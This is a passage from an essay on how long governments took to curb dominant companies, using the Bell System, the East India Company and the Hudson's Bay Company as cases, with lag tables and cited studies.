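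Inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on, even if those patents are free to use, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The researchers compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the 1949 suit with 70,180 patents that Bell did not own. Each comparison patent came from the same year and technical class as a Bell patent and had the same number of citations before 1949. Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups about equally often. They began citing Bell's patents more often in 1955, after Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in the settlement talks. The difference disappeared in 1960, by which time the average Bell patent in the sample had expired.

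The decree increased follow-on invention by 17 percent in its first five years. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. Companies that gained nothing from the new licensing terms did not start citing Bell's patents more often, so a general boom in Bell's fields probably doesn't explain the result. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 suit with helping the commercial semiconductor industry get started.

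But the researchers found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the suit was about. A new company could now use Bell's designs for free but still had almost nobody to sell telephone equipment to, because Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric. Bell did not control the customers in other industries.

The decree therefore did a lot of good, but it did not end the lag. It also kept AT&T out of the computer business, which the company's managers considered a minor concession at the time. A government unwilling to break up a monopoly may still be able to keep it out of new industries.

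### The breakup

Competition returned gradually from the late 1960s, as the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* explains. In 1968 the FCC struck down Bell's ban on connecting other companies' telephones to its network. A year later it let a small company called MCI sell private lines between St. Louis and Chicago, and in 1977 an appeals court opened ordinary long-distance service to competition.

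Bell found ways to limit the damage from competition. Customers who bought another company's telephone had to attach a protective device from Bell, which competitors said was slow to supply it. MCI needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers, and Bell's local companies could charge MCI more for the connection than they charged AT&T's long-distance division.

The Justice Department sued for the third time in November 1974. By then, the FCC had admitted that it could not effectively regulate Western Electric's prices. As in 1913, the government accused Bell of using its control of the network against rivals. Legal disputes delayed the exchange of evidence for more than 30 months, and the trial did not begin until January 1981.

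Several cabinet departments wanted President Ronald Reagan to drop the case, but William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, continued it. In September 1981 Greene refused AT&T's request to dismiss it, writing that the government's evidence showed repeated violations of antitrust law. AT&T also feared a strict telephone bill in Congress and wanted to escape the 1956 decree so that it could sell computers. It agreed to settle in January 1982.

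On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became part of seven independent regional companies. They held about $115 billion in assets, three quarters of the Bell System's total, according to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection*. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier the same quality of connection at the same price. AT&T kept its long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and could now enter the computer business. Most of the press called the settlement a victory for AT&T.

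After the breakup, many customers paid more for local service and reported less satisfaction with its quality. The regional companies began to merge in the 1990s, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name. But the mergers did not restore the national monopoly, because the new AT&T had to compete with Verizon, which also included former Bell companies, and with hundreds of smaller firms.

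Unlike the 1956 decree, the breakup seems to have helped invention in Bell's own industry. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared 232 groups of technologies in which Bell had been active with 6,144 similar groups in which it had not. From 1982 to 1990, the breakup raised patenting by US inventors in Bell's fields by 19 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. They also found a 15 percent increase in oil-related patents after the breakup of Standard Oil.

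People worried that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories. Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the researchers estimated an intact Bell would have, a shortfall equal to 24 percent of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981. But they filed more of the patents that later inventors cited most. These estimates are less certain than the rest of the study because the researchers had to model an intact Bell from the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. Still, any loss at Bell was much smaller than the gain elsewhere.

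Much of the difference between 1956 and 1984 probably arose because the regional companies no longer belonged to the same owner as Western Electric, which gave new equipment makers customers to sell to. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

### The lag under each standard

Bell's dominance was evident by July 1913, when the Justice Department publicly accused it of monopoly in a lawsuit. Bell then controlled only a little over half of the country's telephones, but the suit documented its control of a region.

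| Standard | When Bell met it | Lag from July 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| A binding rule exists | March 1914, with the Oregon decree | 8 months |
| Conduct changes | January 1956, when Bell had to open its patents | 42 years |
| Structure changes | January 1984, when AT&T gave up its local companies | 70 years |
| Dependence ends | About 1986, when the local companies bought much of their equipment elsewhere | About 73 years |

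A binding rule is too low a standard for an effective response. The ICC had authority over interstate telephone service from 1910, so by that standard the government had responded three years before it sued.

The date for conduct is open to dispute. Bell bought fewer rivals for a few years after 1913, but this did not last. The table uses 1956 because refusing to license patents was one of the practices the government had complained about in 1949. Someone who cared more about Bell's ban on other companies' telephones might choose 1968, when the FCC struck it down, or 1979, by which time the FCC had made Bell's protective devices unnecessary.

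A structural change is easy to date, but governments restructure a company to achieve some further result. The Bell breakup, for example, would have done little for other equipment makers if the regional companies had kept buying everything from Western Electric.

The end of dependence is closest to what an effective response means, because a company has power over people for as long as they cannot go elsewhere, but it rarely has a clear date. In 1986 most households still had only one local telephone company, although AT&T no longer owned it. The best choice for Bell is therefore the breakup of January 1, 1984, the state action that allowed customers and rivals to stop depending on AT&T.

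That makes the response lag just over 70 years, more than twice Standard Oil's 32. Recognition took almost no time, because the lag is measured from a federal suit. If the decision lag ends with the suit that led to the breakup, as it did for Standard Oil, the decision took 61 years and implementation took 9. The government acted early and repeatedly, but for most of those 61 years its measures left Bell in control of the network.

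### Monopoly as a bargain

A defender of American telephone policy might say that the government did not lag at all. On this view, it deliberately allowed Bell a monopoly in return for regulated prices and *universal service*, meaning an affordable telephone for nearly everyone. The monopoly lasted 70 years because the government wanted it to continue for most of that time.

A 1921 House report, quoted by the Mackinac Center, concluded that there was "nothing to be gained by local competition in the telephone business". Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act the same year. AT&T later argued that only a monopoly could keep basic service cheap. It charged businesses, city customers and long-distance callers more than it cost to serve them, and used the money to hold down prices for homes and rural areas. A competitor could have taken the profitable customers and left AT&T with the rest. Just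 before the breakup, 92 percent of American households had a telephone.

Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, disputes the history behind this argument. When Vail promised universal service in 1907, he meant that all telephone users should be able to call one another, not that the poor should have cheap telephones. Regulators and telephone companies gave the phrase its modern meaning much later, and it became the standard defense of monopoly in the 1970s, when competition threatened Bell.

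Mueller also argues that competition did more than monopoly to spread the network across the country. Because Bell and the independents refused to connect with each other, each had a reason to reach new places before the other. Thousands of independents started up in towns without telephones, which supports this argument. It is less clear that competition would have brought telephones to the poorest households, and the rise in local prices after 1984 suggests that some customers had benefited from Bell's subsidies.

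Even if Congress intended a bargain, the government did not keep its side for long periods. The public was supposed to get effective regulation in return for giving up competition, but Congress funded too little regulation before 1934. Walker then found that Bell was evading state regulation, and decades later the FCC still could not control Western Electric's prices.

The bargain was also narrower than its defenders suggest. The Willis-Graham Act allowed telephone companies to merge if the ICC approved, but it did not give Western Electric a monopoly on equipment or let Bell keep rivals off its local lines. The Justice Department evidently didn't think the bargain covered either, since it sued over equipment in 1949 and over both in 1974.

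A government that openly decides to allow a monopoly and then regulates it has chosen forbearance, which is different from simply failing to respond. That could excuse some of the delay after 1921. But by 1934 a congressional committee had reported that the regulation barely existed. Even counting from 1934, the breakup took another 50 years.

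## Why governments delay after they see the problem: the East India Company

In 1773 the British Parliament declared that the East India Company's military and civil powers "of right belong to the State". The company went on using them until 1858. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) treats the declaration as one stage in a long dispute over who ruled the company's territories. British politicians saw the problem early, as American officials did with the Bell System. They spent most of the delay deciding what to do and failing to enforce some of their decisions.

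### From trade to taxation

In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the *nawab* (ruler) of Bengal, attacked the company's fort at Calcutta. The company's troops, led by Robert Clive, retook the city in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at the Battle of Plassey in June.

At first the company governed Bengal through nawabs who depended on it. Clive told the directors that "all revenues will belong to the Company" while the nawab Mir Jafar concealed its rule, because other Europeans might refuse to accept a company as Bengal's ruler. In 1765 the company obtained the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from the Mughal emperor. By Srivastava's figures, it now taxed 10 million people, twice the population of England.

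Nobody could hide a grant of that size, so the response lag starts in 1765, after eight years in which the problem was partly hidden. Starting it at Parliament's first inquiry, in 1767, would shorten every figure below by two years.

That inquiry followed the directors' claim that the government had no right to share in Bengal's taxes. Lord Chatham, who led the government, thought the territories legally belonged to the Crown. Charles Townshend, the chancellor of the exchequer, and others thought the company had the stronger claim. Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019) quotes a compromise proposal that called the state and the company "joint captors" of Bengal. The proposal gave the state the larger share because the state had contributed more ships and men. Outside Parliament, a magazine writer wondered in April 1767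 whether the company's growing power would end in "the freedom or the slavery of this island".

The two sides reached a settlement in which the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year and the government stopped pressing its claim to the taxes. The payments gave ministers a reason to want the company's conquests to continue.

Most members of Parliament were less interested than Chatham. *The policy-makers* (Bowen, 2009) finds that few of them thought they had any part to play in Indian affairs, especially before 1772 or 1773, and that they regarded those affairs as the company's internal business. The government's leaders therefore took 2 years to recognize the problem, and Parliament as a whole took about 8.

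### Five acts in 93 years

The company soon ran short of money. Srivastava blames corruption, wars and Dutch smugglers who took over its tea trade in America. In an August 2026 essay for The New York Times that DT Next reprinted, the historian William Dalrymple also blames a famine in Bengal that killed perhaps a fifth of the people, partly because of the company's negligence. In June 1772 a London banker who had speculated in company stock fled, leaving debts of £550,000. His bank failed, a panic spread across Britain and into Europe, and by the autumn the directors were asking the government for a rescue.

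Accounts of the rescue differ on its size. Srivastava writes that the prime minister, Lord North, proposed a bill in exchange for a £1.5 million bailout, while Dalrymple writes that the state advanced £1.4 million in 1773. Their wording suggests that £1.5 million was discussed and £1.4 million was lent, so the lower figure is better for the loan. The House of Lords journal for July 1773 lists the loan as a separate act, but the act's title refers only to "a Sum of Money" without giving the amount.

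In return the company had to accept the Regulating Act, which put a governor-general in charge in India. The Commons had already voted by a wide margin that any territory British subjects conquered belonged to the Crown. But North decided not to press the question of who owned Bengal and left the company's trade monopoly alone.

Parliament tried again ten years later, with a bill in 1783 that would have replaced the company's government with a council appointed by ministers. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) describes how the bill failed in the House of Lords and the ministry fell. A milder law, Pitt's India Act, passed in 1784 with the company's assent. It set up six commissioners to supervise the company's government of India and banned "schemes of conquest". Edmund Burke, who had defended the company's charter in the 1760s, then led the impeachment of the former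 governor-general, Warren Hastings. The trial lasted from 1788 to 1795, and the Lords acquitted him.

The growth of its army shows how little these laws constrained the company. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the company had 50,000 men. By 1803, nineteen years after the ban on conquest, it had about 200,000, roughly twice as many as the standing British army.

| Year | Measure | Years after 1765 | What the company still had |
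|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Regulating Act | 8 | Its territory, army and trade monopoly |
| 1784 | Pitt's India Act | 19 | The same, under government supervision |
| 1813 | End of the India trade monopoly | 48 | Its territory, army and monopoly of the China trade |
| 1833 | End of all its trading | 68 | Its territory and army |
| 1858 | Crown rule | 93 | A corporate shell, until 1874 |

The last of these followed the uprising of 1857, which Britons called the Indian Mutiny and many Indians call the First War of Independence. Hundreds of thousands of people died. The Crown took over the company's territories and army the next year.

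The East India Company kept the powers that alarmed Chatham and Burke, to tax, govern and make war, until 1858. Counted from 1765, the response lag was 93 years, longer than Standard Oil's 32 and Bell's 70. A Glasgow manufacturer who wanted to sell cloth in India could date the end of the lag to 1813, when the company lost its monopoly on trade with India. Dalrymple writes that it took Britain 85 years to get the company back under control. That count fits a start in 1773, with the first act meant to control the company, and so leaves out the previous 8 years, when Parliament mostly took the company's money.

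If the decision lag ends with the act that finally worked, recognition took 2 years, the decision took 91 and implementation took less than one. But Pitt's India Act of 1784 was already meant to give the British government final authority in India. If the decision lag ends there instead, it lasted 17 years, and the next 74 count as failed implementation. On either reading, better information about the company would have saved very little time, because recognition took only 2 years.

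Crown rule ended the company's power but not the harm to Indians. Dalrymple concedes that Britain went on exploiting India's economy much as before. An effective response to a company's power can transfer that power intact to the state.

### Public money and private shares

The British state had depended on the company's money long before Plassey. In 1698 the government borrowed £2 million at 8 percent and gave the lenders the exclusive right to trade with Asia. It could end that right only by giving three years' notice and repaying the loan. The lenders' company merged with the older East India Company a decade later, and the combined company remained one of the government's creditors.

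By the end of the eighteenth century the company was spending about £8.5 million a year in Britain, which Dalrymple puts at about a quarter of the government's annual spending. In a 1781 tract quoted by Marcuzzi and Terzi, the politician Thomas Pownall equated the company's collapse with "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire".

Ministers therefore kept rescuing the company. The Statutes Project's *East India Company Debts* describes an act of 1783 that gave it more time to pay what it owed the public, lent it more money, and let it pay shareholders a 4 percent dividend that Christmas. The company borrowed from the government again under acts of 1810 and 1812. By then the government also owed the company money. Hansard's *Petition from the East India Company* shows that the Treasury could count what the company had spent in India on the Royal Navy toward repayment.

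The 1773 rescue also led to a law that let the company ship its large unsold stock of tea directly from its London warehouses to America, undercutting the merchants there. Colonists threw a cargo of it into Boston harbor that December. Dalrymple holds that Britain lost thirteen colonies because of this law. That overstates its role, since the colonists had been fighting British taxes for years. But ministers did write a law for the whole empire to help one company sell its surplus tea.

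Financial dependence explains why no government would let the company fail. It explains less well why governments did not take more control, because a company that has run out of money is in a poor position to refuse a lender's conditions. The directors did threaten to turn down the 1773 loan rather than accept Parliament's terms. But North's restraint makes more sense as reluctance to damage the monopoly, which was the main way of getting Indian revenue back to Britain.

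Members of Parliament also had their own money at stake. According to Dalrymple, about 40 percent of the House of Commons held company stock at the time of the 1772 crisis. Marcuzzi and Terzi, citing Dalrymple's 2019 book on the company, put the share at nearly a quarter, but they were discussing a scandal of 1693, so the two figures may describe different Parliaments. Investigators in that scandal found that the company had been using its own shares to buy the support of prominent members and ministers, at a cost of £1,200 a year. Afterwards the company mostly backed friendly candidates instead.

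In the 1770s, members of Parliament voted as if they did not want to hurt the Company's share price. They declared that its conquests belonged to the Crown, but nobody acted on the declaration, so it cost shareholders nothing.

Shareholding does not fully explain the delay. The bill of 1783 passed the Commons, where the shareholders sat, and failed in the Lords after King George III made it known that he opposed it. Many people also sincerely objected that control of lucrative posts in India would give a ministry a great deal of patronage to offer its supporters in Parliament. In 1773 the directors had already presented themselves as resisting an abuse of "powers of the State". They were defending their own interests, but there was reason to worry about a prime minister ruling Bengal, just as there was about a company ruling it.

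### Ten months for an answer

A letter from London took about five months to reach India, and the reply took another five. In that time the company's officials could start and end a war. The directors were responsible to Parliament for decisions they often learned about only afterward.

Parliament knew about this problem in 1773. The Commons' Committee of Secrecy, which inspected the company's books that year, set out to establish how far each of its governments in India had obeyed the directors' orders about drawing bills on London, and how far it had exceeded them. (Officials in India raised cash by issuing bills that the company had to pay in London, so by the time the directors saw a bill, the officials had usually spent the money.)

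Later laws ran into the same difficulty. After Pitt's India Act, the directors were supposed to reduce the number of posts in India. They wrote to Hastings that they found it difficult, and often impossible, to learn what the posts were really worth, and left the first round of cuts to him. They had also told him to stay out of disputes among the "Country Powers" (Indian states), but he intervened in Delhi in 1784. He argued that the Mughal emperor did not count as a country power, because a power had to be permanent and the emperor's was a "splendid bubble".

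India's distance from London made every law about India easier to evade, which accounts for much of the failure to enforce the 1784 act but little of the failure to pass a stronger one. The company's directors, the Lords who rejected the 1783 bill and the ministers who accepted £400,000 a year were all in London.

### Privileges that became rights

A government that grants a privilege by charter can normally refuse to renew it. Srivastava's study examines how the East India Company came to argue that its powers were more than a privilege of this kind.

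Srivastava used the records of all 16,740 meetings of the company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. The directors met three times a week and the shareholders every quarter. In the minutes, the directors seldom used the word "sovereignty" and talked about their "rights" instead, so she also looked for claims to sovereignty phrased that way. For the years 1750 to 1775, she counted how often the company's sovereignty came up as an item of business at directors' meetings.

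The count rose around peace agreements with the French in 1753 and 1765 and dealings with the Dutch company in 1761. It rose again from 1765 to 1767, after the grant of the diwani, and peaked in 1773, when Parliament was debating the Regulating Act. Srivastava concludes that "war awakens sovereigns". Each war ended in negotiations that required the company to state what it ruled and by what authority. After repeatedly doing this, its officials came to believe the authority was their own.

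The wording of the company's petitions changed in the same direction. In 1698, when a rival company threatened its trade, the company asked Parliament to protect its "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In the 1770s it dropped "privileges" and "inheritances" and defended only its rights, including an "undoubted legal right" to appoint its own officials in India. A court had anticipated this argument in 1684, when it ruled for the company against Thomas Sandys, an unlicensed trader. The court held that the company's power came from the king, but added that a century of possession "will in time give a right".

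Hastings took the claim furthest. At his trial, Burke read out a passage in which Hastings derived the company's rights over the city of Benares from Mughal law and custom, and said that no act of Parliament had created them. If that was true, Parliament could not take the rights away by amending the charter. The company argued similarly against the 1783 bill, insisting that territory it had obtained by negotiating with Indian rulers was its legal property. By then the government had spent an enormous sum on naval and military operations protecting it.

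It is harder to say how long the argument delayed the government. The directors talked most about their rights in the year Parliament threatened them, but a company whose lawyers were looking for a defense would also have done that. Petitions are formal documents, so the loss of two words from one is weak evidence that beliefs changed. The private letters and the Benares passage are better evidence, because Hastings had little to gain by telling Parliament that its acts were irrelevant.

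Srivastava also argues that the claim eventually hurt the company. Until the 1760s, Europeans were used to *layered sovereignty*, in which kings, towns and trading companies each held some powers of government and nobody insisted on a strict ranking. British politicians found a company that governed in its own right much harder to tolerate than one that governed on the king's behalf, and they responded by insisting that Parliament and the Crown were supreme. The claim of rights probably slowed the reforms of 1773 and 1783 while making some later reform more likely. The minutes she uses end in 1795, so they can't show how much the claim contributed to the acts of 1813, 1833 and 1858.

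### Sparing a national champion

Marcuzzi and Terzi offer a more general explanation of why governments hold back. In a working paper published in June 2026, they compare the East India companies of several European countries with SpaceX, the American rocket company, and argue that rivalry between states protects dominant companies.

The argument starts with a frontier, such as the Indian Ocean in 1600 or space today, where no state can enforce much law. Going there is expensive, and a large company can spread the cost better than a small one, so one company comes to dominate. Its government relies on it to keep up with rival countries. Restraining the company might help those rivals, so the government leaves it alone and grows more dependent on it over time. On this argument, reform comes only after a crisis makes the harm from doing nothing hard to ignore.

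The idea of *structural power* comes from the political economist Susan Strange. A company with structural power can shape the conditions under which everyone else has to act, through its control of security, production, finance or knowledge. For example, SpaceX doesn't have to threaten a satellite operator that has no other affordable way to reach orbit.

By the paper's estimates, SpaceX launched less than 10 percent of the mass that the world sent into orbit in 2014 and close to 80 percent in 2025. Its share of American launches by mass reached 94 percent, although NASA had tried to keep several launch companies in business. In 2025, 72 percent of SpaceX's launches carried satellites for Starlink, its own internet service, which gave it the steady demand that makes reusable rockets profitable. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and Elon Musk,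 who runs the company, threatened in turn to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station.

For comparison, the paper uses the economic historian Jan de Vries's figures for the tonnage of ships sailing from Europe around the Cape of Good Hope. The Dutch company had about 72 percent of this trade at its peak in the 1710s. Dalrymple, making the same comparison with SpaceX, says the English company had about three quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. Its real share was probably lower. As Marcuzzi and Terzi warn about their own estimate for that decade, the available data cover all British trade with Asia, and private merchants had been allowed into the India trade since 1813.

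The paper concedes that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, and the East India Company was dangerous mostly because it did both. It argues that the presence of other people changes what a company does at the frontier but not how it gains power over its own government. The paper also grants that new technology could displace SpaceX, as one East India company displaced another, but it estimates SpaceX's lead at about ten years and argues that the company's practices could become established rules before then.

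Rivalry may partly explain the delay in Britain. England chartered the company partly to stop the Dutch from taking over the spice trade, and the fear of losing ground persisted in the 1780s. In August 1782 the directors agreed to Parliament's demand that they dismiss Hastings, but in October they changed their minds. Britain was at war with France, the company was fighting the Marathas in western India, and the directors thought it improper to remove a successful commander "at a period so critical".

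Rivalry explains the later dates less well. France nationalized its East India company in 1769, and the Dutch state took over its own, effectively bankrupt, in 1795. Parliament ended the British company's India monopoly in 1813, during the war against Napoleon, when a government worried about rivals should have been most reluctant to touch it. After 1815, no European power seriously threatened the British position in India, yet the company governed there for another 43 years. Rivalry helps explain why Parliament hesitated in the eighteenth century, but in the nineteenth the company survived more because it was already running India and replacing it would have been a lot of work.

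Marcuzzi and Terzi think governments will go on sparing their champions, so they recommend measures that reduce dependence on these companies without weakening them. Governments could attach conditions to their purchases, pay to keep a second supplier in business, put a public representative on the board or buy a minority stake. Allied countries could also pool their orders to support a competitor. The board seat is modeled on the governor-general of 1773. That precedent is discouraging because Hastings, the most famous governor-general, fought wars that neither Parliament nor the directors had authorized.

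### Whether reform needed a crisis

Three of the five acts followed disasters. The Regulating Act came after a famine and a bank panic. Pitt's India Act came after the company had nearly lost a war and needed another rescue, and Crown rule came after the rising. Dalrymple's summary of the 85 years includes a famine, a bankruptcy and the bloodiest colonial uprising of the century, which makes it sound as if Parliament could act only after a disaster.

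In 1813 and 1833, however, Parliament took away the company's trade without a disaster of that kind. An act of 1793 had given the company an exclusive right to trade that was due to end on March 1, 1814. Two years before it expired, the directors of Glasgow's chamber of commerce petitioned the House of Commons. According to Hansard, they argued that the company would still exist without the right, but would have to trade on the same terms as everyone else.

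A dominant company normally benefits when a legislature does nothing, but not when its privilege has an expiry date. If Parliament had failed to agree on anything in 1813, the East India Company's monopoly would have ended. The company needed a majority to renew it, so its opponents only had to stop a majority from forming. The opponents also knew years in advance when Parliament would decide and could organize for it.

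Merchants and manufacturers outside London campaigned before both charter renewals, in 1812–13 and 1829–33. They stood to profit from selling to Asia themselves, and free trade was becoming a respectable cause. Kumagai (2008), in *The Lobbying Activities of Provincial Mercantile and Manufacturing Interests*, examines these campaigns to reassess a well-known theory that attributes British imperialism mainly to the financial and landed elite around London.

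The company's finances complicate the case of 1813, since it had needed government loans in 1810 and 1812, and a debtor is easier to pressure. But it had been short of money on and off for forty years and had usually kept its monopoly. The charter's expiry date and the organized opposition set 1813 apart. Marcuzzi and Terzi reasonably cite the 1813 act as reform that came after decades of entrenchment. Yet they also recommend government purchasing conditions on the ground that charter renewals let the state extract concessions at regular intervals, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reform has to wait for a crisis.

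The charter renewals limited the company's power to govern much less than they limited its trade. Glasgow merchants shut out of the India trade could petition Parliament and lobby its members, while farmers who paid the company's taxes in Bengal had no vote or chamber of commerce in Britain. In 1833 Parliament ended the company's remaining trade but left it in charge of India. When the charter came up again in 1853, in peacetime and with no great scandal, Parliament let the company go on ruling, four years before the company's soldiers rebelled.

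## Who bears the cost of delay: the Hudson's Bay Company

The Hudson's Bay Company gave British ministers far less trouble than the East India Company did. It governed its territory at its own expense, and few people in Britain had any reason to want it gone. Trappers with only one legal buyer for their furs had more reason to want this, but they had no vote in Britain. The delay in ending the company's rule was therefore more tolerable to Treasury officials in London than to trappers on the Saskatchewan River.

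### Why the lag starts in 1821

Canada took over Rupert's Land in 1870, a lag of 200 years if counted from the charter of 1670. For most of that time, though, the company did not have the monopoly the charter described.

French forces captured two of the Hudson's Bay Company's main posts in 1686, and France accepted English ownership of the region only in 1713. French traders then went inland and bought furs before they could reach the company's posts on the bay. From 1779 the North West Company, a partnership of Montreal merchants, competed for the same furs. The House of Commons held an inquiry in 1749 into the lands and trade around the bay. The House of Commons' *Papers* includes an extract from the inquiry's report, which Parliament reprinted for another inquiry in 1857. The company had a legal monopoly, but it also had strong competitors and was not evidently dominant, and it kept its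 charter.

The competition became violent. In 1816 a fight at Seven Oaks, in what is now Winnipeg, killed 21 of the company's employees and one man from the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European ancestry. By 1821 both companies were close to collapse, and they merged under the Hudson's Bay name. According to the University of Oxford case study, the merged company had 173 trading posts across 7.8 million square kilometers.

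The British government welcomed the merger and gave the company an exclusive license to trade in the lands beyond Rupert's Land, as far as the Pacific. The lag starts in 1821 because the government, having extended the monopoly itself, knew about it from the outset.

The license was weaker than the charter. According to official correspondence in the Toronto Public Library's digital archive, the company claimed rights of ownership, taxation and government under the charter, but only exclusive trade under the license. The license also lasted only 21 years, whereas the charter had no end date. The Crown renewed the license early, in 1838, which moved its expiry to 1859.

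### The Sayer trial

After the merger the company closed some posts to save money, and First Nations trappers had to travel further to sell their furs, as SaskToday's *The Sayer Trial* recounts. From 1843, people in the Red River Settlement, around present-day Winnipeg, could instead sell furs to Norman Kittson, an American trader at Pembina, just across the border. Selling to him violated the company's monopoly, but many Métis traders did it anyway.

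In 1849 the company's chief officer at Red River, John Ballenden, had four Métis traders arrested as they were about to leave on a trading trip. The case against one of them, Pierre-Guillaume Sayer, which Ballenden meant as a test of whether the monopoly was legal, came to trial on May 17. The company's officials were also the colony's law officers, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, but Britain had withdrawn its small force of regular troops the year before. About 300 armed Métis gathered outside the courthouse.

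Sayer admitted trading in furs but said he had only been exchanging presents with relatives, as was the Indigenous custom. The jury found him guilty but recommended mercy because he had sincerely believed that the Métis could trade freely. Ballenden asked the court not to punish Sayer and dropped the charges against the other three men. The crowd outside shouted "Le commerce est libre!" (trade is free). *Sayer, Pierre-Guillaume* (Dictionary of Canadian Biography) reports that the company then stopped trying to enforce its monopoly and competed with the free traders instead. *Sayer Trial* (Foster, 2006) describes the case as a legal victory for the company that turned into a commercial setback.

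The court had upheld the monopoly, so the trial was not a state response. The company gave way because it had no soldiers and its customers had guns and another buyer nearby. Trappers in the far north had no rival buyer like the one at Pembina within reach, and the company still owned and governed Rupert's Land. For a Métis trader at Red River, however, the monopoly, the most expensive part of the company's power, ended 28 years after the merger and 21 years before the state acted.

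### The inquiry of 1857

The company applied to renew its license in 1857. Hansard's *Select Committee Moved* records Henry Labouchere, the colonial secretary, saying that the government had concluded it had a duty to bring the region to the Commons' attention. A committee of 19 members heard evidence from February to June.

The company told the committee that no part of its territories was well suited to settlement. British and Canadian expeditions were finding the opposite, as Library and Archives Canada's *Fur Trade* points out. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, proposed resolutions against the company, but they failed on the chairman's casting vote. In its final report, reprinted in a history of Manitoba on Electric Canadian, the committee said that Canada, then a much smaller colony to the east, should be able to annex the Red River and Saskatchewan districts. It wanted the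 company to keep its monopoly wherever Europeans were unlikely to settle, "whatever may be the validity or otherwise of the rights claimed".

The license expired in 1859 without renewal. This was a partial measure, because the charter still covered Rupert's Land.

| Event | Years after 1821 | Who escaped the company's power |
|---|---|---|
| Sayer trial, 1849 | 28 | Fur traders around Red River |
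| Select Committee, 1857 | 36 | Nobody yet |
| License expires, 1859 | 38 | Traders outside Rupert's Land |
| Deed of Surrender, 1869 | 48 | Nobody yet |
| Transfer to Canada, 1870 | 49 | Everyone in Rupert's Land, who came under Canadian rule |

The response lag was therefore 49 years, longer than Standard Oil's but shorter than Bell's or the East India Company's. If the government recognized the problem in 1857 and the parties settled on a solution in 1869, recognition took 36 years, the decision 12 and implementation 1. In the other three cases, recognition took nine years at most. The Métis and their allies had been complaining in England since the 1840s, so the government had the information it needed. But it had little reason to treat the monopoly as a problem while the harm fell on other people.

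### The terms of surrender

By the end of the 1850s even the company was willing to give up the prairies, but nobody wanted to pay for the change. Edward Ellice told the committee on the company's behalf that it would gladly cede land for settlement if Canada paid to govern it. The British government refused to buy the company out or to finance a new colony. It could not sue over a charter the Crown had granted, and Canada did not want to risk testing it in court.

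In *Aboriginal Rights Versus the Deed of Surrender* (1992), Frank Tough, a scholar of Native studies, used the company's archives to reconstruct what followed. Railway promoters wanted a route across the territory. The company's governor, Henry Berens, responded, "If these gentlemen are so patriotic, why don't they buy us out?" They did so in 1863 through a new London investment bank, the International Financial Society, which paid £1.5 million for a company that earned about £35,000 a year. The bank then sold shares in it to the public at a total value of £2 million. Canadian officials later complained that this had happened "by some process which we are unable to describe".

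The new shareholders had invested for the company's land and hoped to get £5 million for Rupert's Land, while Canada called the company's claim a "nuisance suit" worth at most £106,431. The delay had made a settlement harder because investors had paid for a right that no court had tested.

In March 1869 the colonial secretary, Lord Granville, gave both sides a set of terms to accept or reject. If either refused, he would recommend that a committee of the Privy Council examine the company's rights. They accepted, after negotiating some details. Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory* gives the text of the Deed of Surrender, which the company signed on November 19. The company gave up its powers of government, its monopoly and its claim to own the whole territory. In return it received:

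- £300,000 from Canada, which borrowed the money with a British guarantee.
- Its trading posts and blocks of land around them, about 50,000 acres in all.
- The right to claim, over the next 50 years, one twentieth of the land opened for settlement in the *fertile belt*, the farmland between the US border and the North Saskatchewan River.
- Freedom to go on trading, with no special taxes.

Manitoba Museum's *Legacies of Confederation* (2017) calls the price a steal compared with the $7.2 million the United States paid Russia for Alaska. That is fair if only the cash is counted, but most of what the company received was land.

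By 1930 Canada had granted the company about 7 million acres. Tough's 1992 article puts its net earnings from land at $96 million between 1891 and 1930. *Financializing a Junk Charter* (Tough 2018) uses the company's annual accounts and finds a surplus of £7.6 million between 1873 and 1931, less than half as much at the exchange rates of the time. The lower figure is safer, and it is still 25 times the cash payment. The company also paid £4.6 million in local taxes, which returned some of the land's value to Canadians.

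The surrender was an effective response because the company could no longer govern anyone or exclude competitors, but it also rewarded the company. Paying the company avoided a court case that might have taken years and that Canada might have lost, but a state that pays generously to end an untested privilege encourages investors to buy similar privileges and hold out for a good price. Compensation is easier to defend when the people who benefit from the change pay for it, whereas most of this payment came from land that Indigenous nations had never surrendered.

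### The people nobody consulted

A British official described the negotiation as one between "the seller and buyer, the Company and the Colony". Neither the Indigenous nations nor the Métis took part. Under the Royal Proclamation of 1763, Indigenous people could surrender their land only to the Crown, and legal scholars whom Tough cites hold that this rule also applied in Rupert's Land. Yet the deed promised the company its share before Canada had made any treaties there.

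The deed's last term left "any claims of Indians to compensation for lands required for purposes of settlement" to the Canadian government and freed the company from all responsibility for them. Tough found two earlier drafts. The first referred to arrangements that "should be made" to satisfy Indigenous claims, and the second to arrangements that "may be necessary".

The day after the shareholders accepted his terms, Granville wrote that Indigenous people would soon be "dispossessed of the lands which they are used to enjoy as their own". He had thought about the issue while drafting the terms but left it out, preferring to rely on Canada's sense of duty.

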